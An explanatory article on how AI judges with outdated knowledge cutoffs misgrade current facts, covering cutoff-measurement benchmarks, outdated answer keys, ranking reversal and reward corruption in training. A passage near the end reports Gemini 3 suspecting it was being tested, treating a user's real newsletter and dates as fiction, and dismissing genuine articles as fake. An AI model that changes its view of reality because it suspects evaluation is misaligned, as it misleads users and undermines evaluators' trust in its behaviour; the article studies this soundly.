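# How outdated knowledge makes AI judges mark current facts as wrong

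## How AI judges grade facts, and where their knowledge stops

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have far more answers to grade than people can read, so they often use another language model to grade them. The grading model is called a *judge* (papers also use LLM-as-a-judge, grader or evaluator), and the answer it grades is the *candidate answer*. A judge learns about the world from text that its developer collected up to some date, but facts keep changing after that date.

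Suppose a company uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with training data up to January 2025, as its judge. The company asks a newer model which Gemini model Google introduced on November 12, 2026, and the newer model answers "Gemini 4 Hydrogen". This is right: Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, announced it that day. But the judge has only the question and the answer in front of it. Its training data predate every Gemini 4 model, and the date in the question lies almost two years past their end. It may well mark the answer wrong. (A judge in this position can also err the other way, and accept an answer that used to be true.)

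### What a judge does

The company in this example runs its judge *closed-book*, meaning without search, documents or an answer key. The prompt contains the question, the candidate answer and instructions, such as to reply "correct" or "incorrect" or to give a score out of ten. The model therefore judges facts using what it learned in training, plus any hints in the wording of the answer.

When a benchmark's makers already have the answers, they usually include a *reference answer* in the judge's prompt. The judge then only has to check whether two short texts name the same model, for example, instead of working out which Gemini model came out in November 2026. In principle it can do this even for an event missing from its training data, though in practice some judges overrule the reference answer.

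A judge may also be given a question with two candidate answers and asked to pick the better one. If one answer is current, the other is outdated, and there is no reference answer, the judge again has to rely on its training to tell which is current. Because the judge only compares the two answers, it picks one even when both are wrong.

Many verdicts from AI judges become published scores. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub how even-handedly its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats politics, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Another Claude model does the grading. In a separate honesty test, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including lying to the user. Most of this grading concerns conduct rather than news, but a reviewer that looks for false statements still needs some view of what is true, and that view is current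 only up to a certain date.

AI judges can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Google Cloud offers customers "model-based reward functions" for tuning Gemini models this way, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for September 2026. A mistaken verdict probably does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because it pushes the model away from the correct answer.

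Companies also check models that are already in use. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement describes a coming option to run automated monitoring of prompts and responses in the customer's own infrastructure. A language model can do such monitoring, but its knowledge has the same limits.

### Stored knowledge and the cutoff

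A model's *stored knowledge*, also called parametric knowledge, is what it can produce from its weights alone. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model normally keeps the same stored knowledge until its developer replaces the model with a new release. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench* that further training is often impractical for a large model and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material impairs what the model learned earlier.

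A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. When facts change after that date, the model can give an outdated answer without warning that it may be outdated. Pęzik and colleagues used an indirect question, asking Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers calls for intervention. The European Union had made that value its biological limit in February 2024, some months after the researchers estimate the model's training data ended. The model answered using older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt about whether they were current.

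A model's knowledge thins out in the months before its cutoff date, partly because text about an event takes time to accumulate. An event draws a few reports on the day, then follow-ups, encyclopedia articles, retrospectives and passing mentions over the following years. A developer who stops collecting text in June has all of this for something that happened two years earlier, but perhaps only the first reports for something that happened in May. New collections also include old text. Pęzik and colleagues summarize earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, which found that outdated pages in web crawls and failures to remove duplicates make a model's effective cutoff differ from the official one.

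Anthropic partly accounts for this by publishing both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is dependable. The two dates can be the same, as on the *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which gives June 2026 for both.

Training also happens in stages, and the data for each stage can end at a different date. Developers first train a model on a large general collection of text, sometimes continue with a smaller and newer one, and then train it on examples of good answers. If the later stages barely cover a subject, the model's knowledge of it stays as the first stage left it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) model card gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains users may find the model's knowledge "limited to January 2025", fourteen months earlier. It does not list those domains, so anyone using the model as a judge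 cannot tell from the card which cutoff applies to a given question.

### Measuring where the knowledge stops

LLMLagBench, which Pęzik and colleagues built at the University of Lodz, estimates models' knowledge cutoffs by asking them about the news and looking for the date at which their answers become much less accurate.

The team sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A language model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, drafted about 8,400 questions from the articles. The researchers reviewed these by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven for each week of the period. They wanted questions nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as when the actor Adan Canto died, rather than questions like when Cinco de Mayo fell in 2021.

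Each model under test answers all 1,713 questions and is told to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. DeepSeek-V3-0324, used again here as the judge, then scores every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. Its scores matched those of two human annotators well on a sample of 500 questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81 and 0.83.

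The last step sorts the scores by date and runs an algorithm called PELT to find the breaks. PELT divides the series into stretches and picks the division that minimizes, roughly, the total error from fitting a flat average to each stretch, plus a penalty for every break. It therefore adds a break only when the better fit outweighs the penalty. The number of breaks isn't fixed in advance, so a model can have two or three partial cutoffs.

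Pęzik and colleagues set the measured dates beside the cutoff that each developer states and the one that each model gives when asked. Some of their results:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured break(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
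| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | none | September 2023 | September 2023, July 2024 |

Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is the worst way to find it. Apart from GPT-4o, every model in the table with a stated cutoff gave a date earlier than the stated one, by six months for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by nearly three years for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Developers' dates are more accurate, but they can be too late. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy drops ten months before its stated cutoff.

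Grok-4, from xAI, comes closest to having a single sharp cutoff. It averages about 1.7 out of 2 from the beginning of 2021 until late 2024, then gets worse in two steps a few weeks apart, while the share of questions it declines to answer rises from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 starts to get worse much earlier. It averages 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. These scores suggest that a judge built on Claude Sonnet 4 is already less reliable on events from early 2024, well before the model's stated cutoff.

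More than a dozen of the models, from nine developers, show an early break in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early breaks may correspond to separate training stages, but it would be odd if nine companies had all ended a stage in the same month. A shared cause, such as a shift in the difficulty of the questions or in the web data that everyone collects, seems at least as likely. Google's statement about Gemini 3.8 Flash is firmer evidence than the early breaks that partial cutoffs exist.

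The final breaks are more reliable, though not exact. A model may decline to answer about a period its training data cover because its developer trained it to be cautious about recent events, which makes the measured cutoff too early. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half the questions in its middle stretch, so it may hold more knowledge than its answers showed. Lucky guesses on questions with only two possible answers can make the measured cutoff too late, as can mistakes by the judge. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked when the boxer George Foreman died (March 2025) and replies that he is still alive. The judge might give this answer a high score because it sounds reasonable. Such mistakes seem to be rare. In one model the researchers checked closely, 20 of 252 answers about events after the cutoff got full marks, and 81% got zero.

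Models also differ in what they do past the cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions after its last break. GPT-OSS-120B declined 32%, and its average score over the whole stretch was 0.19. Gemma 3-4B, the smaller of the two Google Gemma 3 models tested, declined 13%. All of them were explicitly invited to say "I don't know", an option that a judge told to reply "correct" or "incorrect" does not have.

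### How old judges are in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 have fairly recent cutoffs. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for all four current Claude models, from the top-end Fable 5.2 to the small and cheap Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a cutoff of March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains. In early December, a judge built on one of these models was therefore five to eight months out of date, or 22 months in those Gemini domains. None of them could have learned about Gemini 4 Hydrogen in training, so the judge in the opening example would have had the same problem even if the company had picked the best model on the market.

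Part of the gap exists on the day of release, because developers need time to train and test a model after they stop collecting data. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026, two to three months after its cutoff. The delay can be much longer. Google's *Gemini models* page lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a cutoff of January 2025 and a latest update in November 2025.

The rest of the gap builds up while the model is in service, which can be years. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when its stored knowledge will be about fourteen months old. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists an end-of-life date for that model on Amazon's cloud of no earlier than September 8, 2027, more than sixteen months after its cutoff. Much older models are also still available. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* listed models with cutoffs from August 2023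 (Claude Opus 3) to January 2026 (Claude Fable 5). In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, but added that the models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. A company that had set up Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge in 2025 could therefore have kept using it.

Teams have decent reasons to keep using the same judge. Scores from two judges are not strictly comparable, so a team that switches may have to regrade everything it graded before. It also has to validate the new judge. Pęzik and colleagues tried several versions of their grading prompt and tuned the judge's settings until its scores agreed with those of the human annotators, and they would have to repeat that work for a new judge.

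As a result, a judge is often older than the models it grades. LLMLagBench, for example, uses DeepSeek-V3-0324 as its judge and measures that model's final cutoff as July 2024. The judge grades Grok-4 and other models with later cutoffs on questions about events well into 2025. It can do this because every question comes with a reference answer. A closed-book judge of the same age would have to grade those answers using stored knowledge that ended before the events took place.

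## What counts as a staleness error

A *staleness error* is a wrong verdict that a judge gives because the world changed after its knowledge cutoff. A verdict has to meet three conditions to count as one:

1. It is wrong for the date the question asks about.
2. The fact that settles the question arose or changed after the judge's cutoff.
3. The same judge would have given the right verdict if it had known that fact.

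Without the third condition, every mistake a judge makes about recent news would count as a staleness error. Some of these mistakes have other causes, such as misreading a question about last week or favoring the longer of two answers, and the judge would make them even with up-to-date knowledge.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, make the second condition exact for facts such as who leads a country or coaches a team. They store each fact as a dated list of holders taken from the database Wikidata. If a(f, t) is the recorded answer to fact f at time t, and τ is the model's cutoff, then the fact has *drifted* when

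a(f, τ) ≠ a(f, now).

Suppose A coached a football team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from 2023 on, and someone asks in 2026 who the coach is. A model with a 2022 cutoff that names B is repeating what was true when its data ended. The cutoff doesn't explain the same answer from a model with a 2024 cutoff, because C already had the job by then. Elbadry and colleagues studied models that answer questions, but the distinction also applies to judges. A judge that rejects "C" can be making a staleness error if its cutoff is 2022, but not if it is 2024.

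The correct answer also depends on the date in the question. The answer to "Who coached the team in 2021?" doesn't change over time. If B coached the team in 2021 but not in 2026, a judge should accept "B" for 2021 and reject it for 2026.

### Changed facts and new events

The formula above fits *changed facts*, whose answer has changed since the cutoff. A question about a *new event* had no answer at the cutoff. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction while testing ways to update the language model T5, whose web text dated from April 2019. One of its examples of a changed fact is Cristiano Ronaldo's club, which went from Juventus to Manchester United in 2021. Its example of new knowledge is the winner of the 2020 US presidential election.

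When a question is about a changed fact rather than a new event, a judge may have an older answer stored that competes with the candidate answer. The wording of the question can determine which case applies. "Which Gemini model did Google introduce on November 12, 2026?" is about a new event. "What is Google's newest Gemini model?", asked on the same day, is about a changed fact, and an outdated judge has the name of an earlier model stored.

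One event can also change thousands of facts at once. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321 (Phan and Nguyen, 2026, *ViAdminShift*). A judge with an earlier cutoff has an outdated version of nearly every address in the country, so it would make many staleness errors when grading current ones.

### False rejection and false acceptance

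A judge makes a *false rejection* when it marks a correct, current answer as wrong. It makes a *false acceptance* when it marks an outdated or otherwise wrong answer as correct. Both can happen with either kind of fact:

| | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact (the coach in 2026, judge's cutoff 2022) | Rejects "C" | Accepts "B" |
| New event (the Gemini model of November 12, 2026) | Rejects "Gemini 4 Hydrogen" | Accepts an invented model name |

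The two errors are worth counting separately because an overall accuracy figure can hide them. If half the candidate answers are current and half are outdated, a judge that accepts everything and a judge that rejects everything both score 50%, even though they would need different fixes.

When a judge has to choose between a current answer and an outdated one, the two errors can't be told apart, because either way the judge picks the outdated answer. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI judges, gave an early description of the problem in this form. In its example, a judge compares two answers about COVID-19, one that follows the World Health Organization's up-to-date guidelines and one that relies on superseded guidelines from 2020. A judge that hasn't seen the newer guidelines might prefer the outdated answer. The survey presents this as a thought experiment and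 not as a measurement.

### Other errors that look similar

Some wrong verdicts on factual questions come from faulty reasoning rather than outdated knowledge. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to "What is the square root of 36?" One says 6, and the other says 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that prefers the second has failed to check a multiplication, and newer training data wouldn't help. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that judges misgraded even basic math questions that they could answer themselves.

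Ignorance of an obscure old fact is harder to tell from staleness, since the judge lacks a fact in both cases. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law at stated dates between 2001 and 2026, then compared each answer with the recorded history of the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.7% of 880 questions right. It gave a value from an earlier version of the rule 6.5% of the time and another wrong number 46.4% of the time. Of those 408 wrong numbers, 359 appeared nowhere in the recorded history. The model's training data run to June 2026, so its cutoff can explain few of these mistakes. Nicolaysen tested models on answering, not grading, but a judge with the same gaps would misgrade a tax rate from 2009 about as readily as a new one.

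Even an answer that matches an old value may do so by chance, which is more likely when a rule has had many earlier values. In a second run with eight models, Nicolaysen found that outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for values that took effect after a model's cutoff. When he counted only the most recent earlier value as outdated, the gap shrank to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

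A judge may also have the newer fact stored and still use the older one, as Phan and Nguyen found for most of the models that knew about Vietnam's reform. The judge's cutoff doesn't cause this kind of error, although the verdict looks the same as one caused by the cutoff.

### When the answer key is out of date

Sometimes the reference answer is outdated, even though the judge is not. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, includes "What is the most populated country in the world?" and gives the answer as China, but the answer is now India. A judge that follows this reference answer will mark "India" wrong even if it has the current fact, so the reference answer has to be corrected, and switching to a newer judge won't help.

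In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common such keys are. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. They then searched the web for the current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025, and put the questions to eight models released in 2023 and 2024. Seven were fairly small open-weight models (four from Meta's Llama family, two from Alibaba's Qwen and one from Mistral), and the eighth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

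For each question there are now three answers to compare: the key k, the current answer c found on the web, and the model's answer m. Writing N(...) for the number of questions that meet a condition, and n for the number of time-sensitive questions, the three measures are:

- Dataset Drift Score: DDS = N(k ≠ c) / n
- Evaluation Misleading Rate: EMR = N(m = c and m ≠ k) / n
- Temporal Alignment Gap: TAG = [N(m = c) − N(m = k)] / n

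DDS is the share of answer keys that are out of date. EMR is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and is marked wrong for it. TAG is positive if a model's answers match current facts more often than they match the answer key. The EMR and TAG columns below show the range across the eight models.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | DDS | EMR | TAG (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
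| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% | −3.6 to 8.4 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% | −12.4 to 4.9 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% | −4.0 to 13.0 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% | −7.5 to 15.6 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% | 1.4 to 15.9 |

TAG is positive in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and the other 12 all involve Llama models. GPT-4o-mini has the highest EMR on four of the five benchmarks. It also gave the most current answers on all five, so outdated answer keys could wrongly penalize it the most.

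Two of the DDS figures, 63.78% for BoolQ and 24.19% for Natural Questions, look like copying errors. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, and it would be odd if nearly two thirds of the answers had reversed since 2019. When the key and the current answer to a yes/no question differ, any "yes" or "no" matches exactly one of them. The DDS should therefore equal the share of questions on which a model matched only the current answer plus the share on which it matched only the key. For GPT-4o-mini, these shares are 17.1% (its EMR) and 12.7% (its EMR minus its TAG), which add up to about 30%. The same sum for the other seven models gives 26% to 28%. Both published figures are also identical, to the second decimal, to the share of questions in that dataset that the larger Qwen model answered correctly by present-day facts. For Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's results imply a true value of 35% or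 more.

Human reviewers found about 90% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers accurate. Errors inflate DDS in particular, because a wrong retrieved answer will usually differ from the key.

All these percentages refer to time-sensitive questions only. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Jiang and colleagues calculated that outdated keys affect between 0.8% (TriviaQA) and 8.8% (BoolQ) of each whole benchmark. With a DDS of 28%, the BoolQ figure would drop to about 4%. Jiang and colleagues replied that the whole benchmark is the wrong denominator, since the damage can only occur on time-sensitive questions and is substantial there. Which denominator is right depends on how the benchmark is used. Old keys lower GPT-4o-mini's overall TriviaQA score by under half a point, which hardly matters for a general comparison. But anyone using these benchmarks to check whether a model is up to date will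 be badly misled.

Outdated text in the prompt has a similar effect. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, which Jiang and colleagues left out for their main results. When they put it back, GPT-4o-mini's TAG fell from 4.4 to −14.9 points, and TAG also became negative for the other three models that had a positive TAG on BoolQ.

An answer key doesn't need years to go out of date. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look up financial data, compared its own keys for September 14, 15 and 16, 2026. Over those three days the answers to 76 of the 109 questions changed. (An old answer could sometimes still pass, because the grading allows for small differences in the numbers.)

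### A practical test

An evaluator can check whether a wrong verdict is a staleness error by supplying the missing fact and having the judge grade the same answer again. In the Gemini example, the evaluator would add only one line to the prompt: "On November 12, 2026, Google introduced Gemini 4 Hydrogen." If the verdict then changes from "incorrect" to "correct", the judge was able to grade the answer and lacked only the fact.

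A flipped verdict shows only that the third condition holds. A verdict would also flip if the judge were given an old fact it had never learned, such as a Norwegian tax rate from 2009, or reminded of a fact it knew but had not used. The evaluator therefore has to compare the fact's date with the judge's cutoff, preferably a measured one. Asking the judge for the fact directly, with the date in the question, helps show whether the judge already knew it. The evaluator also has to confirm with an up-to-date source that the original verdict was wrong, because the answer key may be outdated.

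Verdicts vary somewhat from run to run, so a flip is weak evidence until the original prompt has been repeated a few times. A second control supplies the same fact alongside a wrong candidate answer, which the judge should still reject. If the judge accepts the wrong answer, the added fact has probably made it more lenient.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, offer a good model for such controls. They tested whether judges notice that an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer citing the old standard and paired it with two dates, one after the replacement, when the citation is wrong, and one before, when it is right. A judge that objects to anything old will pass the first check and fail the second. In a pilot, one open-weight model flagged almost every old citation whatever the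 date. Shah and colleagues also gave a judge credit only if it stated the right reason, that a newer standard had replaced the cited one. Pairing dates and requiring the right reason would also work for news and office-holders.

If the verdict doesn't change, the judge may have been wrong for some other reason, or it may have disregarded the added line. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that judges tend to rely on their stored knowledge when it conflicts with a supplied reference answer. The test will therefore miss some staleness errors, most likely those where the judge strongly favors an outdated answer.

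The supplied fact also has to be current. When Shah and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only the titles, dates and abstracts of the two standards, it caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. It caught only one when they added a line from an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force.

### How staleness errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge accepts 40% of current answers and 90% of outdated ones on questions about changed facts. (The rates in this example are invented.) Its false rejection rate is then 60% and its false acceptance rate 90%. Model A gives the current answer 80% of the time and model B 50% of the time, and all their other answers are outdated. Their expected scores are:

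- Model A: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50
- Model B: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

Model A is right far more often, yet B wins by 15 points.

The general rule uses two quantities from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025): the probability q₁ that the judge accepts a correct answer, and the probability q₀ that it rejects an incorrect one. A model with true accuracy θ gets an expected score of

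q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Each extra point of true accuracy changes the score by q₁ + q₀ − 1 points. For a perfect judge, this value is 1. If it is between 0 and 1, better models still score higher, but by a smaller margin. In the example it is 0.4 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.5, so a model loses half a point of score for every point of accuracy it gains. If the value is below zero, the judge ranks every pair of models in the wrong order, as long as it treats their answers alike.

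Most benchmarks contain many questions whose answers never change, which dilutes the effect. If changed facts make up a tenth of the questions and the two models do equally well on the rest, B's lead shrinks to 1.5 points. That is still enough to reverse the order of two adjacent models on a leaderboard. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias can produce a false claim about which is better.

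An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct its scores. In the example, true accuracy equals (0.9 − score) / 0.5, which gives 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. Evaluators normally estimate the error rates from a sample that people have also graded. For staleness errors, that sample has to contain facts from after the judge's cutoff, because a sample of older questions would make the judge look accurate and leave the ranking reversed.

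### What such a judge would teach

The same judge could supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. If it gives a reward of 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, then at the invented rates a current answer would earn 0.4 on average and an outdated one 0.9. Training on these rewards would therefore teach the model to give outdated answers.

GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If half the answers in a group are current, with an average reward of 0.4, and half are outdated, with an average reward of 0.9, the group's average is 0.65. Current answers average 0.25 below that and become less likely, while outdated ones average 0.25 above it and become more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that subtracting the group average leaves a training signal proportional to J, the acceptance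 rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for incorrect ones. In this example, J = 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens next. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a question, their simplified account of GRPO has it change at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive (or zero, if the model is always right or always wrong). When J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a noisy grader only slows this down. When J is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python code and corrupting the rewards on purpose. Its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below.

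They corrupted those rewards at random, whereas a judge with old knowledge tends to make the same mistake about the same fact every time. A judge that accepts current answers 40% of the time on average may accept them nearly always on some questions and almost never on others. Training would then push the model toward current answers on some questions and outdated ones on others, and the formula can't predict which tendency would carry over to questions outside the training set.

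## Why a judge treats what it does not know as false

A judge with no record of "Gemini 4 Hydrogen" could accept an answer containing that name, or write that it cannot check the answer. Rejecting it requires a further inference, roughly "I have no record of this, so it did not happen."

Treating an unfamiliar claim as false is often reasonable. If someone claims that the president of France resigned in 2015, people who followed the news that year can reject the claim because they would remember a resignation. Someone who spent 2015 at a research station with no outside contact can't make that inference. An AI judge similarly has no news from after its knowledge cutoff, but it may still reject claims about that period because it doesn't recognize them.

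### When a missing record is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what changes at the cutoff. Let T mean that a claim is true, F that it is false, and N that the judge's stored knowledge contains no trace of it. Then

P(T | N) = P(N | T) P(T) / [P(N | T) P(T) + P(N | F) P(F)].

Take a claim about an event well before the cutoff. (The numbers here are invented.) The model being graded is usually right, so the claim starts with a 0.8 probability of being true. A true event has a 0.1 chance of leaving no trace in the judge's stored knowledge. For a false one the chance is 0.95, since rumors and hoaxes occasionally leave some text behind. Finding no trace gives

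P(T | N) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.27 ≈ 0.30.

The probability has dropped from 80% to 30%, and the judge is right to reject the answer.

The drop comes from the ratio between the two chances, 0.1 to 0.95. After the cutoff, true events leave no trace either. Both chances are then close to 1, and the probability stays where it started:

P(T | N) = (1 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.8.

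The judge's mistake is to carry the earlier ratio past the cutoff, where a missing record is no evidence at all. The same formula covers some cases in between:

| Event | Chance of no trace if true | Chance of no trace if false | Probability true, given no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major news, well before the cutoff | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary news, well before the cutoff | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
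| Ordinary news, just before the cutoff | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Any news after the cutoff | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

The third row reflects a model's limited knowledge of the last months its training data covers. A judge should already give little weight to a missing record for those months.

The top row suggests a way to test the explanation. If judges apply the old ratio to events after the cutoff, they should reject major news more firmly than minor news, because a major event would normally have left a lot of text. For example, they should deny the capture of a president more firmly than a second-division football result. The best-known chatbot denials do concern major news, but people are also more likely to share those.

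A judge that reasons correctly and keeps the probability at 0.8 for every answer about recent events still can't tell which 20% are wrong. If it has to reply "correct" or "incorrect", it does best by accepting them all and being wrong 20% of the time. But if the model being graded is right about recent events only 30% of the time, the judge does better by rejecting them all. Some false rejections therefore come from a judge that reasons correctly and has good grounds for expecting most such answers to be wrong.

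Bayes' rule describes which verdicts are justified, but a language model may not reach its verdicts that way. The evidence that models confuse "no record" with "false" comes mainly from what they write when they deny something. Three of the best-documented denials come from chatbots answering users, not grading answers, so they show that the mistake happens but not how often judges make it.

### What day the judge assumes it is

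A judge needs some idea of today's date to recognize that an event falls after its training cutoff, and it can't get that date from its weights. If it assumes that today is close to the cutoff, almost nothing could have happened since, so an event's absence from its training data looks like good evidence that the event didn't happen.

The formula can include the chance that the event is too recent for the judge's training data. Let w be the judge's estimate of that chance, and suppose it is the same for true and false claims. The probability of finding no trace is then w + 0.1(1 − w) for a true claim and w + 0.95(1 − w) for a false one. If the starting probability is still 0.8, the probability that the claim is true after finding no trace is 0.30 when w is 0, 0.44 when w is 0.1, and 0.69 when w is 0.5. A judge that gave even odds to the event being too recent would lean toward accepting the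 answer.

An explicit date can make a judge more likely to mark a correct answer as false. If the judge assumes it is early 2025, November 12, 2026 is still in the future, so it would conclude that an answer describing a product launch on that day as a past event is a prediction or an invention.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that models place the present near the end of their training data. It tested this in two ways. The first was to ask models for the current year, using ten different prompts. The second was to have them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and check the tense of the next verb. A model's implied present is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more likely than "was" and "were".

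In 13 models without instruction training, the implied present was off from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. When asked directly, such models gave inconsistent answers. After instruction training, two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave 2023 whenever they named a year, and 2023 was also when their data ended. The researchers then retrained the smaller version on examples in which they had moved every year forward by 200, and it answered 2223. A model's idea of the current year evidently comes from the years in its training examples. (Putting a different year in the prompt changed the year that models named much more readily than it changed their verb tenses.)

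The study gives weaker support to the idea that this assumption causes false rejections, because van Adrichem and colleagues tested fairly small models and didn't ask them to grade anything. One of their results is evidence against it. When a prompt named an event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models favored the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, after the models' training data ended. An assumed date may therefore cause more false rejections of answers that state a date than of answers that only name an event.

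Google's Gemini 3 showed this assumption when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it in November 2025, the day before its public release. He couldn't persuade the model that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. He showed the model articles and images from that year, and it replied that they were AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

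If a model firmly believes that it can't be 2025, it can dismiss every article from 2025 as fake, so showing it more of them won't correct the belief.

According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model later attributed its mistake to training data that ended in 2024. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, although this one roughly fits the January 2025 cutoff that Google gives for Gemini 3 Pro. Karpathy suspected that he had been using an earlier version with an outdated system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation). If those instructions gave an old date, the model's mistake came partly from following them.

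*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes what happened when Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the model to edit an issue. The system prompt correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025, but in its reasoning the model treated that date as in the future, the newsletter as fiction, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as an invented model. An outdated system prompt can't explain these mistakes. Blair's theory is that Google trained Gemini 3 so heavily on tests that it came to expect one everywhere. If so, an unfamiliar date is only one of several things that make the model suspect a test.

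The behavior described in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, fits either explanation. The post's author asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model's reasoning treated search results from 2026 as signs of "alternate reality or satire". On another question, the model cited the current date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested.

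In both cases the visible reply was mostly fine. Blair got her edits with no hint that the model took her newsletter for fiction, and according to the February post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer. So a wrong idea of the date doesn't always produce a wrong verdict, at least when the model has search results or a document to work from. It is unclear how far the problem extends beyond Gemini 3.

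### The missing search in the Maduro case

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (CJR, 2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The version Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

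Wired blamed these answers on the models' cutoffs and called them expected behavior. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models whom Wired had consulted, similarly argues in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that they are inevitably stuck at the time of their training.

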